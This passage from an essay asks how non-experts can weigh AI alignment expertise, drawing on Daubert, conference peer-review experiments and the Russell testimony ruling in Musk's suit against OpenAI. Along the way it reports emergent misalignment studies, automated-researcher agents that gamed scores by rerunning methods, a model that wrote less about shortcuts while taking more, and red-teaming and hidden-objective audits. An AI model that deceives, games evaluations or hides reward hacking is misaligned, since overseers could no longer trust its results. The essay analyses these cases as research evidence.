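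The hidden list is a good design because respondents did not know which results were real. People who know how an experiment came out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. But surprise ratings do not specify probabilities. A respondent who calls a result "highly surprising" might have given it a 2 per cent chance or a 20 per cent chance, and those answers would get very different Brier scores.

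### Those who say they expected it

When the result came out, a number of people said online that it was obvious. They argued that if a model learns to harm users in one way, it will harm them in others. Even the referees of the published paper disagreed. In the *Peer Review File*, one calls the result very surprising, while another thinks earlier work made it unsurprising.

Such a claim counts as a prediction only if it was recorded before February 2025, when the first version of the paper appeared. Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory or argument that had predicted this kind of generalisation. The claim would also have to be specific. One commentator had expected that interfering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways, which was right but would have been equally right if the model had become rude or worse at arithmetic.

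People who found the result obvious could still have shown their understanding by predicting the results of the follow-up experiments. The effect also appeared in a model that had never had safety training. Most stronger models showed it more, and the rate rose to about 50 per cent in GPT-4.1. *Position* (2026) reports that harmless training data can produce it too. Misaligned answers made up 5.9 per cent of coherent replies after training on unusual tastes in art and 4.5 per cent after training on toilet humour, compared with 4.0 per cent in an earlier study that used misaligned code. Someone who thought the model had simply learned to be malicious should have predicted that harmless data would not have this effect.

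Forecasters would first have to agree on a measure. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the measured rate of misalignment depends on the AI model that grades the answers, the threshold for calling an answer misaligned and the choice of questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect more brittle than earlier work implied. A few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but this result depended largely on how long the training answers were. A researcher who predicted "no broad misalignment" could therefore be wrong on one set of questions and nearly right on another.

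*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* treats the survey as evidence of "an alarming gap in our understanding of model alignment". The survey is evidence of a gap, but it is a poor measure of how large the gap is. Betley and colleagues investigated this result because it was strange, and it became famous for the same reason. Even if researchers correctly predicted the results of nineteen experiments out of twenty, the twentieth would get most of the attention. Estimating their accuracy would require asking them about ordinary experiments as well.

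### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) came closer to a fair sample, because it compared many ideas on the same problems. The study had AI agents work on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed training methods, tried them and read about each other's results. Each method got about half an hour of training on one chip, and the agents had up to 48 hours to work on each failure.

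The organisers scored each method by the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If a model scores 60 out of 100 on an honesty test and training raises this to 80, the method has achieved half of the possible improvement. Each failure had three to five tests, and the organisers combined the shares with a geometric mean, which for three tests is the cube root of their product. Shares of 40, 40 and 10 per cent give about 25 per cent. A method scores zero if even one test shows no improvement, so the agents could not succeed by fixing only one test.

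For comparison, 28 researchers contributed 30 ideas. They had at least a year of experience in AI safety, had written a paper on one of the failures, and had up to eight hours each. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after searching for 6.4 hours on average. On three, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities.

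The comparison was unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans submitted an idea and never saw how it did, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the best of many attempts also favors lucky scores. If every method were equally good and the scores differed only by random error, the best of 150 would score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, only about 1.0. The result therefore shows that a long search with feedback outperforms an experienced researcher's first guess, but not that the agents would make better first guesses.

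The organisers also tested human judgment more directly by comparing 30 new searches that started from the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. A good starting idea from an expert seems to help little on problems where an agent can try a method in half an hour.

The improvements carried over to other tests. The organisers hid one test for each failure from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. The chosen methods also worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. In automated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure. But when agents could work on only one test, the improvement did not generalise.

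The claim that the methods preserved the models' other abilities is weaker. The check could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and five of those drops were between 9.5 and 12 points, just small enough to pass. The models may have become less reliable at doing what users ask in exchange for some of the gain in safety.

Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its alignment score to 65 per cent. The version that Anthropic released scored 72 per cent. But here the search was trying to improve results in the automated conversations, so they were not a separate check, and the 65 per cent may overstate the improvement. None of the experiments tested whether the gains last after a lot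 of further training on other tasks.

### Checking a training-effect claim

The contest also suggests how an outsider could check the training-effect claim, that a new method cut a model's deceptive answers on a test from 20 per cent to 5. The first thing to check is the number of questions. On a test of 200, about the average in the contest, deceptive answers would have fallen from 40 to 10, which is far too large a drop to be luck. On a test of 25, the contest's minimum, they would have fallen from 5 to about 1, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

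The outsider should then ask how many methods the researchers tried before this one. Monitoring during the contest found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had merely rerun the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Human researchers can do the same without thinking of it as cheating. A fresh test that wasn't used to choose the method removes most of the advantage of a lucky score.

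A researcher who makes many claims that a method works can build a record of how often those claims hold up in new tests. That record would support the researcher's next claim of the same kind. It would not show that the researcher can predict which methods will work, because someone could try a hundred methods at random and accurately report the one that succeeded.

### The cost of a record of research judgment

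Showing that someone can choose the better of two proposals takes many more results. If a researcher chooses correctly 65 per cent of the time, a funder would need about 85 pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing this from random guessing. Somebody would have to carry out both proposals in each pair. The fellowship proposals behind TASTE each needed at least one person for four months. At that rate, the 170 projects needed to test one researcher's judgment would take nearly 57 person-years.

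Automated researchers could make this much easier for failures that have good tests. Before training a model, each agent in the contest had to describe its method in a short paper, which the system then locked. About 1,600 of these descriptions exist, and most have a measured result. Organisers could show pairs of them to alignment researchers, ask which method did better, and compare the answers with the scores. They should choose pairs whose scores differ by more than random error, and recruit people who have not seen the results. A hundred pairs at ten minutes each would take a researcher about two working days.

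Good scores on such a test would justify trusting that researcher's choice between two training methods meant to reduce a measurable failure. They would be weaker support for a choice between two ways of detecting deception, unless both could be tested on the same planted lies. They would be very little support for a choice between proposals in what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, because carrying out both would only produce two more arguments for people to judge.

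## Peer review and general acceptance

No experiment can yet settle a dispute between two plans for controlling AI systems that don't exist, so an outsider has to rely on what other experts think. Two of the Daubert factors, peer review and general acceptance, rest on such opinions.

In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court valued peer review because other scientists' scrutiny makes it more likely that a method's flaws will be found. It did not require publication, since a sound idea may be too new or too specialised for a journal. In *Kumho Tire Co Ltd vs Carmichael*, it added that a claim may not have been reviewed only because no scientist had ever been interested in its particular application.

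The low-risk verdict is often in this position, because it concerns one company's model, used in one way, for a few months. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, took four months to review its 2021 submissions, and a company could replace its model in that time.

### Two committees for the same paper

Conference acceptance is useful evidence only if it depends more on the paper than on who reviewed it. NeurIPS organisers have twice tested whether it does by sending about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees.

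Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit the 2014 experiment, which they ran as the conference's chairs. Of 166 papers, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 26 per cent. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, repeated the experiment with 882 papers in 2021, without telling the committees. Both committees accepted 99 papers, and they disagreed on 203, or 23 per cent. Two committees that each accepted 22.7 per cent of papers at random would have disagreed on 35 per cent (2 × 0.227 × 0.773), so the actual rate of disagreement was about a third lower than the rate expected by chance.

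Some of these papers were borderline. The disagreement in 2021 falls to 16 per cent if we count a narrow acceptance paired with a rejection as agreement, and likewise a narrow rejection paired with an ordinary acceptance. But on 24 papers the two committees reached opposite decisions, each unanimously.

An outsider normally sees only one committee's decision. In 2021, a paper that one committee accepted had a 49 per cent chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15 per cent for a paper that one committee rejected. Acceptance is therefore real but far from conclusive evidence that other reviewers would like the paper. Honours add less evidence than they seem to. The two committees picked 29 and 25 papers for talks or special mention, with only 3 in common. They also flagged 23 and 22 papers for possible ethical problems, again with only 3 in common.

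These two experiments are the only direct measurements. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used public review scores from ICLR, another leading AI conference, to estimate how often two committees would have disagreed about a paper. The estimate was 20 to 25 per cent of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no clear trend, although submissions grew 24-fold. The real figure may be somewhat higher, because when Huang tested the method on the 2021 experiment, leaving out withdrawn papers, it predicted 22 per cent disagreement, but the committees had disagreed on 27 per cent.

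### Whether reviewers are right

Two committees could agree perfectly and both be wrong, for example if they chose papers by counting the references. Cortes and Lawrence use this example to explain why they also compared the 2014 scores with an outside measure, the number of citations each paper had received seven years later. They found no significant relation between scores and citations among 414 accepted papers (correlation 0.05, standard error 0.05). Higher scores went with more citations among the 680 rejected papers they traced to other outlets. They concluded that the reviewers were good at recognising poor papers but bad at recognising good ones.

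Part of that contrast may be statistical, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores and any relation is harder to see within a narrow range. Citations are also a proxy, since they measure attention, which a paper can attract by making an interesting error.

Reviewers of a finished paper know how its experiments came out, and good results can make a weak design look sound. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, used an AI model to extract the hypothesis and experimental plan from ICLR papers, leaving out the results. Machine-learning researchers then judged 327 of these plans, with one researcher per plan. *SoundnessBench* compares their judgments with the soundness scores that ICLR reviewers gave the complete papers.

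The percentages Ho and colleagues report imply that the researchers and the reviewers agreed on 260 of the 327 plans, or 80 per cent, compared with about 56 per cent expected by chance. Most of the disagreements were over plans from papers with high scores. The researchers rejected 50 of those 119 plans, while they agreed with the reviewers on 191 of the 208 plans from papers with low scores. Good results may have made the reviewers too lenient, or the extracted plans may have lacked details that made the full papers convincing. Agreement on ordinary papers is probably lower than 80 per cent, because the sample excluded papers with middling scores and papers whose reviewers disagreed about soundness. As with TASTE, the test of research judgment built on researchers' preferences, nobody knows which side was right.

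AI reviewers did not solve the problem. Twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, approved on average 74 per cent of the plans from low-scoring papers. When told to be strict, they approved only 20 per cent of those plans but also rejected almost two thirds of the plans from high-scoring papers. Stronger models have appeared since, but a funder who wants to use one should still check how much its verdicts depend on the wording of the request.

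### How alignment researchers review each other's work

Alignment researchers submit papers to conferences, where a few unpaid reviewers typically read each paper without knowing who wrote it. Some also publish in journals. Researchers post much of this work online long before publication, and others criticise it on forums and build on it. Many company safety reports never go to a conference or journal. METR has reviewed some of Anthropic's reports, and the terms of at least one review let Anthropic veto or redact it.

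A conference guarantees that somebody will read the paper and gives the researchers a chance to answer criticism. If nobody criticizes a forum post, readers may have found no flaw, or nobody competent may have looked. When a company report has been reviewed, an outsider has to ask who chose the reviewer and whether a hostile review would have been made public.

The paper on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to write insecure code made it malicious on other subjects, went through formal and open review. It appeared online in February 2025, and *Nature* later published it with the referees' reports and the researchers' replies.

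### What the referees caught

According to the *Peer Review File*, Referee 1 recommended acceptance after the first revision, but Referee 2, who worked with a co-reviewer, still had "substantial reservations." The journal published the paper after a further revision.

Referee 2's criticism improved the evidence. The researchers had found that training a model on numbers with unpleasant associations also made it misaligned, and Referee 2 asked for control experiments. The researchers trained models on two sets of ordinary numbers, and neither became misaligned, so training on numbers was not enough to cause the effect. At Referee 2's request, they also tested the insecure-code model with less randomness in its answers and still found the effect.

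Referee 2 also made a weaker objection, that the result was unsurprising because earlier work had identified a single internal pattern that controls whether a model refuses harmful requests. The researchers replied that refusal was different, because their model gave harmful answers to harmless questions. They had also compared their model with a "jailbroken" one, trained to comply with harmful requests, and found that the two behaved differently.

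The referee's main demand was for evidence from subjects other than code. By then, other groups had found the effect after training models on bad medical, legal and financial advice, and the *Nature* editor let the researchers answer the referee partly by citing those studies instead of repeating them. Referee 2 complained that those studies had not been peer reviewed.

### What the forum caught

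*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* was one of the follow-up studies. When its researchers discussed it on a forum, a commenter asked why they presented it as a replication of the original result rather than a failure to replicate it.

The commenter first pointed to the choice of questions. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions the original researchers had selected, but only 5.7 per cent of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. According to the commenter, the jailbroken model's rate was 5.2 per cent, practically the same.

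The follow-up study had produced much higher rates of misalignment by training models on bad advice written in English. The commenter objected that the test questions also asked for advice in English, so the training now resembled the test more closely. The commenter took the two studies together to show that misalignment spreads easily between similar tasks and only weakly between different ones. The researchers replied that going from recommending the wrong vitamin to suggesting that a user murder her husband is a large jump, even if both are advice.

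They did not resolve this, because they disagreed about what "broad" misalignment means. But the commenter also made predictions that an experiment could check. One was that a model that had not yet learned to act as an assistant would give misaligned answers after far fewer training steps.

Referee 2 had noticed the same drop on the 48 questions and asked for a larger set. Neither referee's report compares the lower figure with the jailbroken model's, a comparison that directly challenges the claim that the two models behave differently. But in reply to Referee 2, the researchers pointed to their results for the stronger GPT-4.1, which gave misaligned answers to the 48 questions much more often. The sharper objection was raised on the forum and the best answer to it was given in the journal's review, so an outsider would have needed to read both exchanges to follow the argument.

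### Whose acceptance counts

In Kumho Tire, the Supreme Court warned that general acceptance does not show reliability when the discipline itself is unreliable, as with astrology. Astrologers agree that the planets influence people's lives, but people who doubt this rarely become astrologers. Alignment has a milder form of this problem, because many people joined the field already believing that AI could be catastrophic, and their agreement on that point partly reflects who joined. Epidemiologists may also choose their field because they worry about epidemics, but their methods have a long record of results that others could check. For the same reason, agreement among alignment researchers deserves more weight on whether a training method works, which others can check, than on whether humanity will survive.

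A wider community avoids some of this selection but knows less about the subject. Surveys suggest the choice of community makes a large difference. In 2021 Rob Bensinger surveyed people working on long-term AI risk. The 44 who replied gave a median chance of 30 per cent that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what people intended. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their median estimate for human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. The questions differed, and most people invited to each survey did not answer, so the comparison is rough.

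The groups differ less about whether the subject deserves attention. In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. A vote among people who have mostly not met that argument is weak evidence of whether it is sound, although someone can reject it without knowing its name.

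Machine-learning researchers can also be collectively wrong about their own field, as they were about how soon AI would solve a famous mathematical problem. Scientists outside the field can tell whether an experiment had proper controls, and they may notice habits that specialists no longer question. For example, Referee 2 complained that "emergent" has a different meaning in the study of complex systems, and the researchers kept the word partly because AI researchers already used it. But most scientists outside the field have no basis for an opinion on how a model's behaviour will change as it becomes more capable.

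The International AI Safety Report is the nearest thing to an official statement of what experts accept. About a hundred experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contributed to its first full edition in January 2025, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries and several international bodies. The contributors found broad agreement that the AI of the time could not escape human control. They also reported that experts disagreed about whether later systems might do so within several years, with some considering it implausible and others likely. A policymaker can cite this disagreement to reject claims that experts agree on the danger or on its absence. But the broad agreement was about models that companies have since replaced, so it needs to be checked again with each generation.

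### Cheng's consensus rule

Cheng (2022), in *The Consensus Rule*, argues that courts should scrap Daubert because it requires judges and jurors to make expert judgments they are not competent to make. A court would ask, for example, whether the relevant expert community believes that a chemical causes cancer, rather than whether it does. This goes further than Frye, which still let an expert with an accepted method offer a conclusion that most colleagues reject.

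The surveys of judges support Cheng's diagnosis, since few judges could explain falsifiability or error rates. Caudill, Collins and Evans (2024), in *Judges should be discerning consensus, not evaluating scientific expertise*, also accept that judges and juries typically cannot settle technical disputes. But Robert Evans, a social scientist at Cardiff University, argued in an earlier reply to Cheng that judges should keep a revised hearing, in which they would use the state of expert opinion to decide which experts may testify and how much weight each deserves.

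*Consenus is Not Science*, a post on the lawyer's blog Schachtman Law, objects that consensus is only a proxy for validity and that lawyers would fight over whether a consensus existed. It cites as an example Cheng's own reading of a 2016 statement by the American Statistical Association, and reports that a committee of leading statisticians later rejected that reading. *Further Thoughts on Cheng's Consensus Rule*, from the same blog, adds an apparent consensus in 2007 about a drug's safety, which a large trial later contradicted.

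The drug example shows that consensus can be wrong, but a judge in 2007 might not have done better by weighing the studies alone. The objection about litigation is more serious for alignment, because the two sides would argue over whom to count. If the survey figures above are roughly right, a company would want the court to ask machine-learning researchers, while its critics would prefer alignment researchers.

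Cheng's question is also harder to use when the field is divided, as it is over the extinction probability, because there is no consensus to defer to. In court, the side with the burden of proof would normally lose. Outside court, somebody first has to decide who bears that burden. A company could release a model if the regulator had to show that experts agree it is dangerous, but would have to wait if the company had to show that they agree it is safe. So the rule leaves the hardest choice to the policymaker. It is more useful for narrower questions, such as whether training on one kind of bad answer can affect a model's behaviour elsewhere.

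### Whether standing reinforces itself

Some people in the field worry that its standards of good work have become circular. Respected researchers decide which work is good, and others gain respect by producing work those researchers like and by agreeing with their views. If the early judgments were poor, the field could keep rewarding the same mistakes. This happens to some extent in every discipline, but experiments can eventually show that a respected scientist is wrong. Conceptual alignment research has few experiments that could do this.

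Such a circle can form without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose two equally good researchers each submit four papers, and each paper has a one-in-four chance of acceptance. Each researcher has a 32 per cent chance of getting nothing accepted and a 26 per cent chance of getting at least two papers in. If the luckier one then attracts better collaborators and more funding, that researcher's next papers may really be better, and the first success will look like a sign of talent.

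The *Peer Review File* contains a mild example of a paper's reception being used as evidence of its merit. The researchers told *Nature* that their paper had gained 72 citations in about seven months and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all published follow-up work. Referee 1 also treated the amount of follow-up as a sign of the paper's significance. This is reasonable, because other groups had found the effect in their own models. But the number of citations alone would have been much the same if the field had merely found the topic exciting.

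TASTE offers some evidence against a strong version of the worry. If researchers succeeded mainly by absorbing a shared taste, experienced researchers should agree about which proposals are good. In TASTE, they agreed about pairs of proposals only about half the time. However, an AI model generated those proposals, and they carried no well-known researchers' names. People who disagree about anonymous work may still agree about work by a well-known researcher.

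To test whether a researcher's standing shapes how others rate their proposals, organisers could give raters the same set of proposals, with the real names on half the copies and no names on the rest. Standing would be shaping the ratings if well-known people's proposals scored higher with their names on and raters also agreed more with each other. The names might still be useful information, since a respected researcher may be more likely to carry out a plan well.

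The organisers could test this against outcomes by asking both prominent and little-known researchers to predict which of the automated researchers' training methods had worked best. If the prominent researchers did no better, their standing would not reflect skill at this kind of prediction. If they did much better, the circular account would be wrong, at least for measurable failures. For conceptual research, the nearest substitute would be to list researchers who took a specific, unpopular position that later proved right, and check whether their standing rose afterwards. The list would have to include researchers who left the field, because those are the people a closed circle would have driven out.

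## Experience and credentials: the ruling on Stuart Russell's testimony

A judge who cannot assess a field's methods may look at the expert's career instead. In March 2026, a federal judge in California did this when ruling on Stuart Russell's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Musk had co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and alleged that it had abandoned its charitable mission to make money. His lawyers wanted Russell, an AI safety expert and computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, to tell the jury about the dangers of AI.

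OpenAI asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to exclude Russell's testimony under Rule 702 and Rule 403. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence when the danger that it will unfairly prejudice the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof.

### Three opinions admitted and one excluded

Russell offered four opinions, which the judge lists in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026):

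1. AI is a powerful technology that will transform society.
2. Without more investment and a better understanding of how to control it, AI carries substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and harm to whole systems.
3. Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or surpasses human abilities, despite the risks.
4. If nobody deals with these risks adequately, they could become catastrophic.

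Gonzalez Rogers found Russell qualified because he had studied AI for nearly fifty years and published extensively on it, including on safety. OpenAI objected that he had no opinion on its own safety practices. She replied that general testimony about AI could still help the jury decide whether OpenAI had broken its commitments to Musk by pursuing profit, and she admitted the first two opinions.

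OpenAI argued that Russell's third opinion rested on "nothing more than Russell's say-so" and an anonymous news article. The judge pointed to his long experience, including his policy work, and cited an earlier case in which forty years in an industry was enough to support testimony. She also noted that Russell had cited the enormous private investment in AI. That investment is better support for an opinion about what motivates executives and governments than fifty years of computer science, because anyone can check how much companies spend.

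The judge excluded the fourth opinion, for which Russell had cited other people's estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. OpenAI complained that he had not analysed the estimates, and Musk's side confirmed at a hearing that he did not adopt them as his own. The judge held that an expert cannot merely be a "conduit" for what others have said, and that the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed the value of an opinion that relied on unsupported probabilities. She did not have to decide whether anyone could test such probabilities.

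In her ruling on Russell, Gonzalez Rogers discusses none of the five Daubert factors: whether anyone has tested his opinions, how often his past judgments about AI were wrong, what standards he followed, and whether his peers have reviewed or accepted these particular opinions. The law allows this, since the factors are optional and experience can support an opinion. But under the advisory committee's notes to Rule 702, a witness who relies mainly on experience must explain how it leads to the conclusion, why it is a sufficient basis and how the witness applied it to the facts. The judge does not go through those steps for Russell's opinions. The opinions were also very general, so there was little in them to test.

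Gonzalez Rogers examined method more closely when she ruled on C. Paul Wazzan, Musk's expert on damages. She cited Kozinski's 1995 opinion on the Bendectin experts, in which he refused to accept qualifications and assurances alone. Wazzan had estimated that 50 to 75 per cent of OpenAI's value came from Musk's contributions. He based this on Musk's share of the early funding, the stake Musk would have had under a 2017 proposal, Musk's stake in his own AI company, xAI, and Musk's non-monetary contributions to OpenAI. The defendants objected that this was not an accepted method. The judge answered that the circumstances were unusual and that Wazzan had explained why each consideration mattered and how together they led to his range.

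Nobody can check Wazzan's percentage against an outcome, because nobody can rerun OpenAI's history without Musk. The jury still heard it because Wazzan had adopted the number and shown his reasoning. An expert who defended an extinction probability in the same way, in a case where extinction was relevant, might therefore get a different ruling from the one Russell got. That expert would have explained the probability, as the court required, without showing that it was accurate.

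### What the jury heard

On 30 April, before Russell testified, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that the judge had barred only numerical estimates of extinction, and he proposed to show the jury a slide that mentioned the risk of a catastrophe. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that the judge refused to let Russell discuss catastrophe or extinction at all, because the trial was about a charitable trust, not AI safety.

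NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that Molo protested that the risks were "scientifically accepted" and that many experts around the world believed in them. He was appealing to general acceptance, the standard under the old Frye test. Experts disagree widely in surveys about the size of the risk, but even complete agreement would not have helped Molo, because by then the judge's objection was that the subject was irrelevant to the case. She added that a federal court might one day hold a trial about the risks of AI. A judge in that trial could not dismiss the question of those risks as easily.

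Russell testified on 4 May and was the only expert Musk called to speak directly about AI technology. eWEEK's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that he described cybersecurity threats, misalignment and the pressure to reach AGI first, and said there was a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety". On cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers narrowed the testimony's relevance to the case, since Russell had not come to assess the company's internal safety policies. His opinions were general, and they left the same gap between "capable of causing" and "caused" as the Bendectin experts' testimony.

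According to TechYes' live account, *Individual vs systemic risk* (2026), Russell said that computer science students were already having trouble finding work and that he expected the trend to accelerate. OpenAI's lawyer objected that this was speculative, and the judge asked Musk's side to move on. But the prediction was one of the easier things he said to check, because employment figures would show within a few years whether it was right.

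The jury sided with OpenAI within two hours, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The defence had argued that Musk sued too late, so the verdict does not show what jurors thought of Russell.

OpenAI's motion called Russell a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "alarmist", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. The Midas Project, a campaign group that had opposed OpenAI's restructuring, criticized the motion, pointing out that Altman and Russell had both signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) reported Altman's signature at the time. The charge of inconsistency is fair, and it undermines any suggestion that only cranks worry about extinction. But the statement gave neither a probability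 nor a method, so Altman's agreement gives Russell's view more standing but doesn't show that it is reliable.

### When experience produces skill

Gonzalez Rogers treated Russell's nearly fifty years of study as a reason to hear his testimony. For decades, psychologists were split into two camps over whether long experience makes people's judgments accurate.

Gary Klein belonged to the camp that admired experts. He had studied fire commanders, who usually considered only one plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they foresaw a problem. Other researchers in his camp found that nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first the nurses could not explain how. Daniel Kahneman was more sceptical. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he had interviewed candidates for officer training and felt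 sure he could tell how each would perform. He still felt sure after results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value.

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree when they began a joint project, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions that intuition must meet before it deserves trust.

The first is a regular environment, one with reliable signs of what is happening or about to happen. A burning building probably gives such signs before it collapses, even if the commander who reacts to them cannot list them. Share prices are different, because any public information that predicted a price would already have changed it. A regular environment can still involve a lot of luck, as in poker, where good players lose many hands but learn which bets are favourable.

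The other condition is a chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A commander who orders a crew out of a house soon learns whether the floor gave way, but an officer selector never finds out how a rejected candidate would have done.

Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected the people he suspected and his hunches came true. The accidental penalty in Google's training run could have misled developers similarly, because the model wrote less about shortcuts while probably taking more of them.

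An expert's confidence is a poor guide to their skill. Kahneman and Klein explain that people feel sure of a judgment when the evidence for it is consistent, even if it is thin and repetitive. An outsider learns more by asking where the expert could have acquired the skill.

Researchers on Klein's side most often identified experts by asking their colleagues, so part of the evidence for trusting experience rests on reputation. Sceptics like Kahneman usually applied a stricter test, comparing experts' judgments with outcomes or with a simple formula. Kahneman and Klein accept peer opinion only when there is evidence that it reflects objective success, such as fires that did less damage.

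They may also have been too pessimistic about forecasting. They inferred from Tetlock's early results that no one can make accurate long-term political predictions. The superforecasters he later found suggest that a field can be more predictable than its typical experts' record implies, though they don't suggest that anyone can forecast decades ahead.

### Livestock judges and stockbrokers

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed studies of many occupations. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary, he found that experienced people performed well as livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. They performed badly as stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts.

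The two groups differ in the conditions they work under, whatever their prestige. A grain inspector examines a sample that doesn't change, sees thousands of similar samples and can learn the right answer. A psychiatrist deals with people who change, sometimes because of the psychiatrist's own advice, and may never learn what happened to them. Shanteau found that stable subjects, predictable outcomes, experience and good feedback all favoured real skill. *Expertise in Decision Making*, a later review by Larrick and Feiler, describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise develops only under conditions researchers can specify.

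Court judges are on the second list, which fits the evidence that judges miss flaws in experts' studies. A judge who lets a bad expert testify rarely finds out, so thirty years as a judge may teach very little about screening experts.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both lists because they are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Financial auditors do well with figures such as unpaid invoices, but may do much worse with signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is normal among professionals. It also produces overconfidence. A financial analyst who gets plenty of feedback on short-term questions can become confident there and carry that confidence over to long-term questions, where feedback is slow, rare and ambiguous.

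### A red-teamer, an auditor and a strategist

Alignment experts do very different kinds of work, and some kinds meet the two conditions better than others. A red-teamer attacks a model to find ways of making it misbehave. They can see within seconds whether the model gives the forbidden answer or refuses, and they can try hundreds of attacks in a week. Similar tricks often work on similar models. This is a good environment for acquiring skill, although part of that skill goes out of date when companies train their next models to resist known attacks.

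Red-teamers know when an attack works, but when every attack fails, they cannot tell whether the model is robust or a better attacker would have broken it. An outsider hardly needs to trust a red-teamer who claims to have broken a model, since the model's output proves it. A claim that nobody can break the model depends heavily on the red-teamer's judgment, which experience has trained much less for this question.

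Someone who audits models for hidden objectives gets little feedback on the job. If one model in 100 has such an objective, an auditor who examines 20 models a year has a 37 per cent chance of seeing none in five years (0.99 to the power of 100). An auditor who missed one would probably not be told. In an auditing game, the organisers can plant a fault in half of the models and reveal the answers the same week. An auditor who has played fifty games may therefore have learned more than a colleague who has done fifty real audits, at least about planted faults. It is still unknown whether that learning helps with natural faults.

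A superintelligence strategist plans how people should handle AI systems far more capable than themselves. No such system exists to learn from, and no plan has yet succeeded or failed, so neither condition holds. The closest occupation on Shanteau's lists is probably intelligence analyst. Thirty years of thinking about superintelligence may make someone quicker, better read and more persuasive, but it cannot have trained their intuition against results.

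The strategist may still be right. Kahneman and Klein write about intuition, but a strategist can set out an argument whose steps other people can examine. Someone who has worked on the problem for decades has probably heard more objections and dropped more bad ideas than a newcomer. Even so, people should judge the conclusion by the argument and give little weight to the strategist's long career.

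In fifty years of AI research, Russell has had many chances to see which systems worked, which failed and how. That experience supports his second opinion, about malfunction and misuse, but he has had no such feedback on global catastrophes. Gonzalez Rogers made roughly the same distinction, though she based it on whose numbers Russell was using.

### Choosing between experts without being one

An outsider often has to choose between experts who contradict each other. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's 2001 paper "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" sets out five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use:

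1. the arguments that the rival experts give for their own views and against each other's;
2. agreement from other experts;
3. assessments of the experts by people qualified to judge them, including degrees and professional honours;
4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. their track records.

The arguments are hard for a layperson to use directly because many of the premises are technical, but Goldman thinks they can still help indirectly. If one expert keeps answering the other's objections while the other only repeats the original point, a listener has some reason to think the first knows more. Goldman admits that a fluent speaker may just be a practised debater. Written exchanges reduce this advantage because they give a slow thinker time to reply. In the dispute over emergent misalignment, a careful reader who didn't know how to train a model could still see that the researchers answered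 one objection with new results from a stronger model.

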